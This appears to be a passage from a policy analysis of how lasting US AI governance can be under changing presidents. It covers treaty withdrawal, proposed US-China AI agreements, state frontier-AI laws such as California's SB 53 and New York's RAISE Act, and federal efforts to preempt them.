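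The effect of paralyzing an agency depends on what the statute lets developers do in the meantime. If they may train any model unless the agency objects, a president can end oversight by removing the agency's staff. If they need approval first, removing the staff would stop every large training run, so even a president who disliked regulation would have a reason to keep the agency working. An approval requirement makes oversight harder to end this way, but it also lets a careless or hostile president halt the industry by neglecting the agency, and developers would fight it much harder in Congress.

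The ruling may also affect officials below an agency's leaders. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly fire officials whom agency heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service says the decision may affect civil service protections. A testing agency depends on specialists who can earn far more at the companies they examine. If they could also lose their government jobs for an unwelcome finding, the agency would have trouble keeping them.

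### AI bills after the 2026 elections

Congress has passed few laws about AI, and they mostly deal with narrow problems or the government's own research and use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites have to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the act 409 to 2, so it is unlikely to be repealed. But the FTC enforces the removal rule, so the president controls the officials who decide when to act.

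CAISI had no such foundation when it began. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, under its earlier name, but didn't pass the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would have given it a permanent legal basis. Congress can leave that kind of funding out of the next year's spending bill.

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

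Amodei's outline would let development continue but require testing, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

A ban could stay in law for decades without a yearly vote, but a president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. Amodei's system would need money and skilled staff every year, so opponents could weaken it gradually without attracting much attention. The new department Sanders and Casar propose would have the same problem.

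Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of the votes in each house (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), including many Republicans. Democrats can use their control of the budget to bargain, but Congress may also take up bills to override state AI laws, and a deal could trade state protections for federal ones.

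Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act over Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. The act was part of the annual defense bill, which Trump had vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Both Biden and Trump later used the act's definition of AI in their executive orders. An AI provision is more likely to become law in a bill that both parties feel they have to pass, but a provision that members accept because it's in the defense bill is unlikely to impose heavy costs on powerful companies.

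Supporters of regulation could wait for a friendlier president in 2029 and try to pass a stronger law. But if they passed it on a party-line vote, it could become the next majority's first target, as the clean-energy credits did. A compromise that Trump signed in 2027 or 2028 would probably be weaker. It might cover little beyond testing models for cyberattacks, a danger both his order and Biden's addressed. But it would come from a divided government, and Ragusa found that such laws tend to last longer. Republicans would also find it awkward to campaign against a law their own president had signed.

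## Treaties and the president's power to leave them

A president can usually withdraw the United States from an international agreement without Congress, even one the Senate approved, though he can't repeal a statute that way. This is a serious problem for plans in which China limits its AI development in return for American limits, because China would be relying on every later president to stay in the agreement.

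### Three ways to join an agreement

To make a treaty under the Constitution, a president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, got 71 votes. A treaty banning nuclear tests got 48 in 1999 and failed. Because 34 senators can block a treaty, presidents make most international agreements in other ways.

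Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each chamber, as it does with an ordinary law. Modern trade deals are usually approved this way, and in 1948 Congress used the same method to let President Truman bring the United States into the World Health Organization (WHO). A president can also make an agreement alone if he already has the legal power to carry it out. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change this way in 2016. His administration argued that existing law was enough, partly because the agreement didn't make countries' emissions targets legally binding.

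All three kinds of agreement bind the country equally under international law. Leaders also make political promises that aren't legally binding, such as the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. Iran shipped more than 11 metric tons of enriched uranium to Russia under that deal, and Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018. China could end up in a similar position if it revealed where its AI chips are and the US then left the agreement.

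### Why presidents can leave all three

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end a defense treaty with Taiwan because he was about to recognize the government in Beijing. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1955, and its terms let either side leave after a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed a vote of the Senate or of both chambers.

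In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts shouldn't answer. Justice Powell thought a court could answer it, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it hadn't done. The treaty ended on schedule, and later presidents have left other agreements without asking Congress. The president controls the diplomats who deliver the notice of withdrawal, and foreign governments accept it as valid.

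Powell's opinion suggested a way for Congress to resist, and Congress tried it in the annual defense bill of December 2023. The law bars a president from leaving NATO without either the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it forbids spending money on a withdrawal. If a president tried to leave anyway, a court would face the direct conflict between Congress and the president that was missing in 1979. The court still might not rule, because it's unclear who would be entitled to sue.

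Congress had tried before to slow a withdrawal, and failed. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. In 2019 Congress required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice to leave. Trump's officials gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional. The United States left that November, and Biden decided not to rejoin.

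Even if the NATO law holds, it does more to keep the United States in the alliance than to guarantee help for its allies. The treaty lets each member decide what help to send when another is attacked, so a president could stay in and send very little. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, but a president could obey it and still refuse to let inspectors into American data centers.

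### The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol

The Paris Agreement took effect on November 4, 2016, four days before Trump won his first election. Members had to wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving, so the earliest possible exit was November 4, 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The United States left that day and rejoined under Biden 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

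The Paris Agreement's waiting period for withdrawal kept the United States in the agreement for all but the last eleven weeks of Trump's first term. But it did not preserve American climate policy, because Trump had announced in June 2017 that his government would immediately stop carrying out the agreement.

In January 2026 Trump also directed the government to leave the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. Only members of the convention can belong to the agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 consent would still cover rejoining, while others think the president would need a new two-thirds vote. If so, 34 senators could block a return to an agreement that Obama and Biden each joined without a Senate vote.

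The United States has had a much steadier record with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Senate approved it 83–0 in 1988, and in 1990 Congress wrote the phaseout into the Clean Air Act. The protocol has 197 members, and Finke finds that none has left.

In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These coolants had replaced some of the chemicals the protocol banned. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020, before the Senate had approved the amendment, Congress passed a law to cut American production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, as part of a large spending bill that Trump signed. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favor.

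The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Senate consent made the difference, because the Senate had also approved the parent climate treaty, the Taiwan defense treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. A two-thirds vote is probably a sign that an agreement already has broad support. Obama avoided asking the Senate to approve the Paris Agreement because he would have lost the vote.

The domestic laws matter more. If a president left the Montreal Protocol, the Clean Air Act would still forbid American companies to make the banned chemicals. He would harm diplomatic relations and gain very little. Congress never passed a similar law for the Paris targets, so American compliance depended heavily on agency rules that changed with each administration. A domestic law gives only partial protection. In 2025 Trump's EPA proposed giving companies more time to stop using HFCs in some equipment, but the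 agency can't change the overall schedule that Congress set.

Industry also had reasons to support the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest maker of the original ozone-destroying chemicals, expected to sell substitutes, and American companies later developed replacements for HFCs too. The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters could lose some customers if the United States left. The Paris Agreement had business supporters, but it threatened the main products of coal and oil companies and had no comparable trade penalty.

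The Kigali Amendment is largely a climate agreement, so climate politics alone can't explain the different outcomes. Its supporters asked companies to replace one coolant with another they could also sell. A ban on training stronger AI models would give developers no such substitute. A testing requirement might do better, because a company that has already paid for testing would want its foreign competitors to pay for testing too.

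### Few countries leave treaties, but the United States often does

Countries rarely leave treaties. Finke's survey includes six global agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. Together they have about 1,060 memberships, counting a country once for each agreement it belongs to. Only two countries have left any of them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognize its withdrawal, and the United States left the Paris Agreement twice.

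This average is as misleading for AI as the average for executive orders was. Most members of the biological weapons treaty have no wish to build biological weapons, so they give up almost nothing by staying in. Some countries also stay in a treaty and break it, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted his country had done with the biological weapons treaty. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and only 57 of 194 had done so by that September.

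Treaties that limited American and Russian weapons are a closer comparison because they restricted the two countries most able to use the technology. Four of the most important have ended.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
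| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defenses against long-range missiles, lasted thirty years and through four changes of party in the White House. Finke considers it similar to a limit on AI because both sides gave up a possible military advantage, including in technology they hadn't built yet. A member could leave only if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, but each country decided for itself whether that had happened. President George W. Bush withdrew, saying the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states, and no court or international body could overrule him.

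Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because Russia was violating it, and NATO allies agreed that Russia was in violation. An AI agreement might produce many more disputes about compliance, since inspectors would have to determine what a cluster of chips was computing as well as count the chips. A president who already wanted to leave could treat an ambiguous finding as proof of cheating.

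New START expired in February 2026. Biden had extended it two weeks after his inauguration, but the treaty allowed only one extension. Keeping its limits in a treaty after that would have required a new agreement and 67 votes in the Senate. Trump wants a new deal that includes China, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. In November 2026 the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

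### Testing the exit clauses in proposed AI agreements

A notice period is the time between a country's announcement that it will leave a treaty and its release from the treaty's obligations. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. That is fairly short and would be at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied.

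Finke chose it in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center. The members would need to be free to respond before the data center is finished, and the fastest construction so far took about four months. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause at all.

The same clause works badly against a president who simply dislikes the agreement. If he took office on January 20, 2029, and gave notice that day, the United States would be free of the agreement on May 20, with 44 months of his term left. Finke's agreement limits the computation used in training, so companies could apparently spend those four months building data centers and start training as soon as the limits ended. China would have only four months to decide whether to do the same. A cautious Chinese government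 would probably prepare for a US withdrawal from the beginning, which would make the agreement less useful even if no president withdrew.

The president might not need to give notice. If the agreement had taken effect in 2027, its first five years would end in 2032, during his term. He could then end the agreement by rejecting every proposed condition for raising the computing limit and refusing to extend it. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide instead, but this would help only if the United States accepted a group that could outvote it.

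MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, so the president in this example would have to wait until January 20, 2030, to leave. During that year, the United States would have to help other members confirm that it couldn't develop dangerous AI after leaving. It would have to permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or send them abroad to places the treaty's executive council approved. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

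A president who wanted to leave the treaty to build stronger AI would therefore have to give up the hardware needed for it, along with the chips that run ordinary AI services. It's hard to imagine a president agreeing to that. Congress set a far milder condition when it let Truman bring the United States into the WHO, requiring the country to pay that year's dues before leaving. The United States left in January 2026 without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025.

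If a president refuses, the draft relies mainly on force. Members could respond to dangerous AI development with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, even against a country that had left. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States is far stronger than North Korea, and a Chinese strike on an American data center would risk nuclear war.

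The treaty's trade rules might be more effective, because they work somewhat like those of the Montreal Protocol. Members couldn't sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. If Taiwan and the Netherlands enforced the ban, the United States would run short of new chips within a few years of leaving. However, both depend on American military support, so a president could put enormous pressure on them to keep selling.

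Scher and colleagues list stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Members could put important data centers in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Each option would restrict a president even if he ignored the treaty's text, but it would also give foreign governments power over computers that American businesses use every day. That would make it much harder to get 67 senators to agree.

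Making lawful exit too painful is also risky. Finke warns that a country with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to break the agreement. Under MIRI's rules, a president who leaves lawfully loses the country's chips and waits a year, while one who expels the inspectors avoids both. Other members might then get less warning than they would under Finke's four-month clause. MIRI's long notice period is useful only if breaking the treaty has worse consequences for a country than leaving lawfully.

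Omitting an exit clause wouldn't solve this. Under the widely accepted rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the members intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But a president could still stop complying. Finke assumes that, without technical means of enforcement, the main penalty would be damage to the country's reputation.

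A president could also weaken MIRI's treaty without leaving or openly breaking it. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which would have to approve every surprise inspection by consensus. The American member could therefore block surprise inspections of American sites. The council could also veto changes to the computing thresholds, so a hostile president could block updates the treaty needs. China could still rely on its own intelligence agencies and the routine monitoring of declared data centers. But Scher and colleagues have given both countries considerable power to obstruct the treaty so that they will stay in it.

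### What the United States and China put in writing in 2026

The two governments have agreed to far less than either proposal would require. Biden's officials held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the delegations a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

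Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents from the two countries. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But Trump revoked one of their main American sources, Executive Order 14110, before they published. They added a note about the revocation, though they expected the US to remain willing to talk to China.

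After a long gap in talks between the US and China on AI, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on it between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The talks planned for September would be the first of their kind under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

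The clearest written result came from Xi's visit to Washington that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text, with "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither version limits what anyone may build, mentions inspections, or explains how a country would leave.

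Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would be broader than the understanding Biden reached on nuclear weapons. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement and reports only that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

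These modest steps could still be useful. A working channel might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Scher and colleagues include hotlines and a joint declaration by the two leaders among the early steps toward the treaty they propose. The dialogue also takes few resources and commits neither side to much, which probably improves its chances under the next president.

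Turning the dialogue into an agreement with technical details is harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that this requires agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on what the leaders decide. Most of the senior American officials who would do that work are replaced every four years. A new president who lost interest could leave the next meeting unscheduled without having to give notice or withdraw from anything.

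## State law and federal attempts to displace it

A new president can revoke orders, replace agency rules and leave treaties, but can't repeal a state law. Governors and state legislators answer to their own state's voters, and in many states one party wins for decades. Democrats have held California's governorship and both chambers of its legislature since 2011, while the White House has changed parties three times. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, California and New York passed laws on frontier developers that use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's took effect on January 1, 2026.

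State law can implement only part of an AI transition plan. A state can require developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, but the Constitution forbids it from making treaties, and it doesn't control chip exports. The federal government can also override state laws, and Trump and his allies in Congress have been trying to override those on AI since 2025.

### How federal law displaces state law

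The Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. Courts also find preemption when a company can't obey both state and federal law, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law. An agency rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency that power.

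A president generally can't preempt state law by executive order alone, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI. President George W. Bush tried something similar in 2005, when he issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners after an international court had ruled in their favor. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the memorandum didn't override the state's own rules.

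Congress's power to preempt state AI laws has limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal law setting testing rules for AI developers could clearly displace state testing rules. A law that only told states to stop regulating AI would be easier to challenge, though its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to be free from state regulation.

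Congress can also attach conditions to federal grants. These conditions aren't orders, because states may refuse the money, but the Court still limits them. Congress must state the condition clearly and relate it to the purpose of the grant, and the threatened loss can't be so large that the state has no real choice. An agency that imposes a condition Congress didn't write is in a weaker legal position than Congress would be.

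The federal government can also sue a state on the grounds that its law is preempted or unconstitutional, but whether it brings or continues such a suit depends on who is president. In 2019 Trump's Justice Department sued California for linking its carbon market with Quebec's, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020, and the department dropped its appeal after Biden took office.

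### State mandates for renewable electricity

States have regulated energy against some presidents' wishes for much longer than they have regulated AI. Their main tool has been the renewable portfolio standard, which requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. By the late 2010s, 29 states had one, and most kept or raised their targets regardless of who was president.

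In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied clean-energy laws in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas to find out why states that had passed ambitious laws later weakened them. She attributes this partly to what she calls the "fog of enactment". When legislators vote on a new policy, nobody knows exactly what it will do, so electric utilities and fossil fuel companies may let it pass. Once they see what it costs them, they fight it in the legislature, before regulators and in court. The policy survives if the industries it created have grown strong enough by then to defend it.

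Ohio passed its renewable energy standard in 2008 with almost no opposition. In 2014 the legislature froze it for two years, and in 2019 it cut the target from 12.5% to 8.5% in a law that also subsidized two nuclear plants. Prosecutors later showed that the plants' owner at the time had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, who is serving a 20-year sentence. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 but left the lower renewable target in place.

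Repeal did less damage in Kansas, which made its mandate a voluntary goal in 2015. Kansas utilities had already built most of the wind power they needed, and wind now produces about half of the state's electricity. Texas met its 2025 target about fifteen years early and ended its mandate in 2023. Timing explains much of the difference, because repealing a mandate matters less once the industry can compete without it. Ohio weakened its standard when the state still had little wind or solar power.

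Stokes's explanation fits AI laws only partly, because opponents have been much less uncertain about what the laws would do. Frontier developers and their investors anticipated the proposed rules and lobbied before enactment. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, SB 1047, in September 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got the legislature to soften its law before she signed it. An AI law that passes after this kind of lobbying may be less vulnerable to later repeal or weakening, since its opponents have already won concessions, but it is also likely to require less of developers.

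### How a past reversal weakens the next law

After a state has reversed a policy, companies may trust its next one less. Kira Fabrizio tested this in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013). It is hard to observe directly how stable companies think a state's policy is, so she used the state's history as a measure. In the 1990s, many states passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition. After California's power crisis in 2000 and 2001, several of them, including Nevada and New Mexico, repealed or suspended those laws.

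Fabrizio then compared what happened when states adopted renewable standards. A wind farm is expensive, is hard to move and takes many years to pay for itself, so its owner has to believe that the standard will last. She found that a standard brought in less new renewable investment in states that had earlier reversed their market reforms.

Because the earlier reversal concerned a different policy, companies seem to have concluded that the state's promises were unreliable, not that the renewable standard itself was flawed. Fabrizio couldn't assign reversals at random, so the states that reversed their reforms may have differed from the others in ways that also discouraged wind farms. But her result is what we would expect from the example of the $100 million testing laboratory, since past reversals are some of the best evidence a company has about whether a rule will last.

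### The northeastern carbon market

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants, started in 2009 with ten northeastern states. Each state limits emissions and sells allowances to the plants. Nine of the ten remained members when the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

The states that left did so because of state politics. New Jersey's Republican governor, Chris Christie, took the state out at the end of 2011, and his Democratic successor brought it back in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021 under a law that Democrats had passed the year before, and a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, withdrew it at the end of 2023. He did this by repealing a regulation, but a state judge ruled in November 2024 that he had needed the legislature's approval. Pennsylvania's governor joined by regulation in 2022, but lawsuits kept the state from taking part. In November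 2025, his successor, also a Democrat, agreed to abandon the program to end a long budget dispute.

State policies can therefore be as fragile as federal ones when a governor makes them alone or when the parties alternate in power. The states whose policies have been steady are mostly those where the same party keeps winning or both parties accept the policy. This makes an AI law in California more valuable for long-term governance than the same law in a state that changes parties every eight years. Most of the leading American developers also have their headquarters in California.

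### California's permission to regulate cars

California's vehicle rules have faced much more disruption because they need federal consent. The Clean Air Act preempts state emission standards for new vehicles, but lets California set stricter ones if EPA grants a waiver. Other states may then copy California's rules. EPA is supposed to grant the waiver unless it finds specific faults in the request, and it has granted more than 100 since the 1960s.

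The waivers became partisan when California sought them to regulate greenhouse gases. George W. Bush's EPA refused the first request, and Obama's granted it in 2009. Obama's EPA granted a broader waiver in 2013, Trump's withdrew the main parts of it in 2019, and Biden's restored them in 2022. In December 2024 EPA approved California's plan to require all new cars sold in the state by 2035 to be electric or otherwise able to run without emissions.

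Congress canceled that approval in 2025 with the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities overturn recent rules. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that a waiver isn't a rule, so the act didn't apply. Republicans went ahead, the Senate passed the resolution 51–44, and Trump signed it in June, along with two others on trucks. California and ten other states sued the same day. If the resolutions stand, a later EPA may be unable to approve anything substantially similar without a new statute, so the next reversal could be much harder than the previous ones.

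State AI laws don't need a waiver, because Congress hasn't preempted them. But a federal AI law could copy the California waiver arrangement by generally banning state rules and letting a federal official grant exceptions. Supporters of state regulation might accept that as a compromise. Presidents can't repeal state laws, but the history of the California waiver suggests that they could withdraw these exceptions.

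### What California and New York require

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in the previous year, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState, reported by S&P Global. Most are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied reports from the AI committees of 18 states and found that the reports consistently gave more weight to benefits than to risks, which they tended to discuss only cursorily.

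California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law to address catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Hochul signed eight days after Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. Both laws define catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

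| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Published safety framework | Describes the developer's approach to testing for and reducing catastrophic risks | Describes its measures "in detail" |
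| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, and much sooner if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest must summarize their assessments of its catastrophic risks. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

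This improves on Biden's reporting rule in one respect, because anyone can read a published framework and check whether the company is following it. But each developer writes its own framework, and neither state can stop it from training or releasing a model. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated both provisions away. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

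The modest duties probably help the laws last. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act, and a company that already publishes a safety framework gains little from fighting a law that requires one. New York also protected the new office's funding by charging the large developers for its costs, so a legislature that lost interest couldn't defund it just by leaving it out of the state budget. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit to enforce AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

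California has since begun to prepare for outside checks with two auditing laws, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations with the expertise to evaluate AI risks, using criteria the agency must write by January 1, 2028. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. If these laws create a profession with clients and income to protect, they will also create the organized defenders that Stokes found many young energy policies lacked.

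### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. Developers and companies using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. The companies using them would also have had to assess the systems' effects, adopt a risk management policy and explain decisions to the people affected.

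Colorado's original AI law never came into force. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes how it was delayed and replaced. The law was due to start on February 1, 2026. After amendments stalled in the 2025 session, Governor Jared Polis called legislators back that August, but they could agree only to postpone it until June 30, 2026. A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools then negotiated a replacement, SB 26-189, and the state House passed it 57–6 on May 9, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

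The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the specific duty to prevent discrimination and the requirements for risk policies and impact assessments, and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws instead. People must still be told when an automated system will help make an important decision about them, and anyone who gets a bad result can correct the data and ask for a human to review the decision.

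Colorado reversed itself even though Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout. Governor Polis had doubts about the original law even when he signed it, and Bullock notes that Polis was willing to support broad federal preemption to get rid of it. Federal pressure may have hurried the legislature in 2026, but the legislature had already delayed the law in August 2025, before Trump's order. The main cause seems to have been that companies found the law burdensome and its supporters couldn't agree on how to fix it.

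Other states have also pulled back. Arnold & Porter report that Utah narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025, Texas passed a less strict bill than it had first considered, and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill as burdensome. Connecticut instead added rules in 2026 on AI in hiring and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

Colorado's experience is less relevant to SB 53, which is already in force and covers a handful of very rich companies instead of thousands of employers and lenders. But it shows the danger of a long wait between passing a law and enforcing it. Nobody had yet paid to comply with Colorado's law or benefited from its protections, so legislators could replace it without taking much away from anyone. New York's RAISE Act has been exposed to the same risk for a year.

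### The ten-year moratorium

Congressional Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws in the 2025 tax and spending bill. The version the House passed in May would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, a period that included the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections. The bill set no federal safety standards to replace the state ones.

Senate rules for budget bills required the moratorium to concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz tied it to BEAD, a $42 billion program for extending fast internet service. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, accused him of holding the whole program "hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025)). Bullock reads the final drafts more narrowly, as putting a state's broadband money at risk only if the state accepted a share of $500 million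 in new funds.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium. Opposition was less firm than the margin suggests. A compromise that would have cut the ban to five years had collapsed the day before, and even Cruz voted to strike the moratorium once it was clear that it would lose. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill, which also failed.

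### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, doesn't preempt anything, for the reasons above. It tells federal agencies to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers "onerous".
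- States on that list lose their share of the unspent broadband money, and other agencies look for grants they could withhold.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones.
- The FTC explains how its ban on deceptive business practices might preempt state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress.

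A leaked draft of Trump's executive order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. The final version mentions neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk, though it still criticizes Colorado's law. Bullock thought these changes lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

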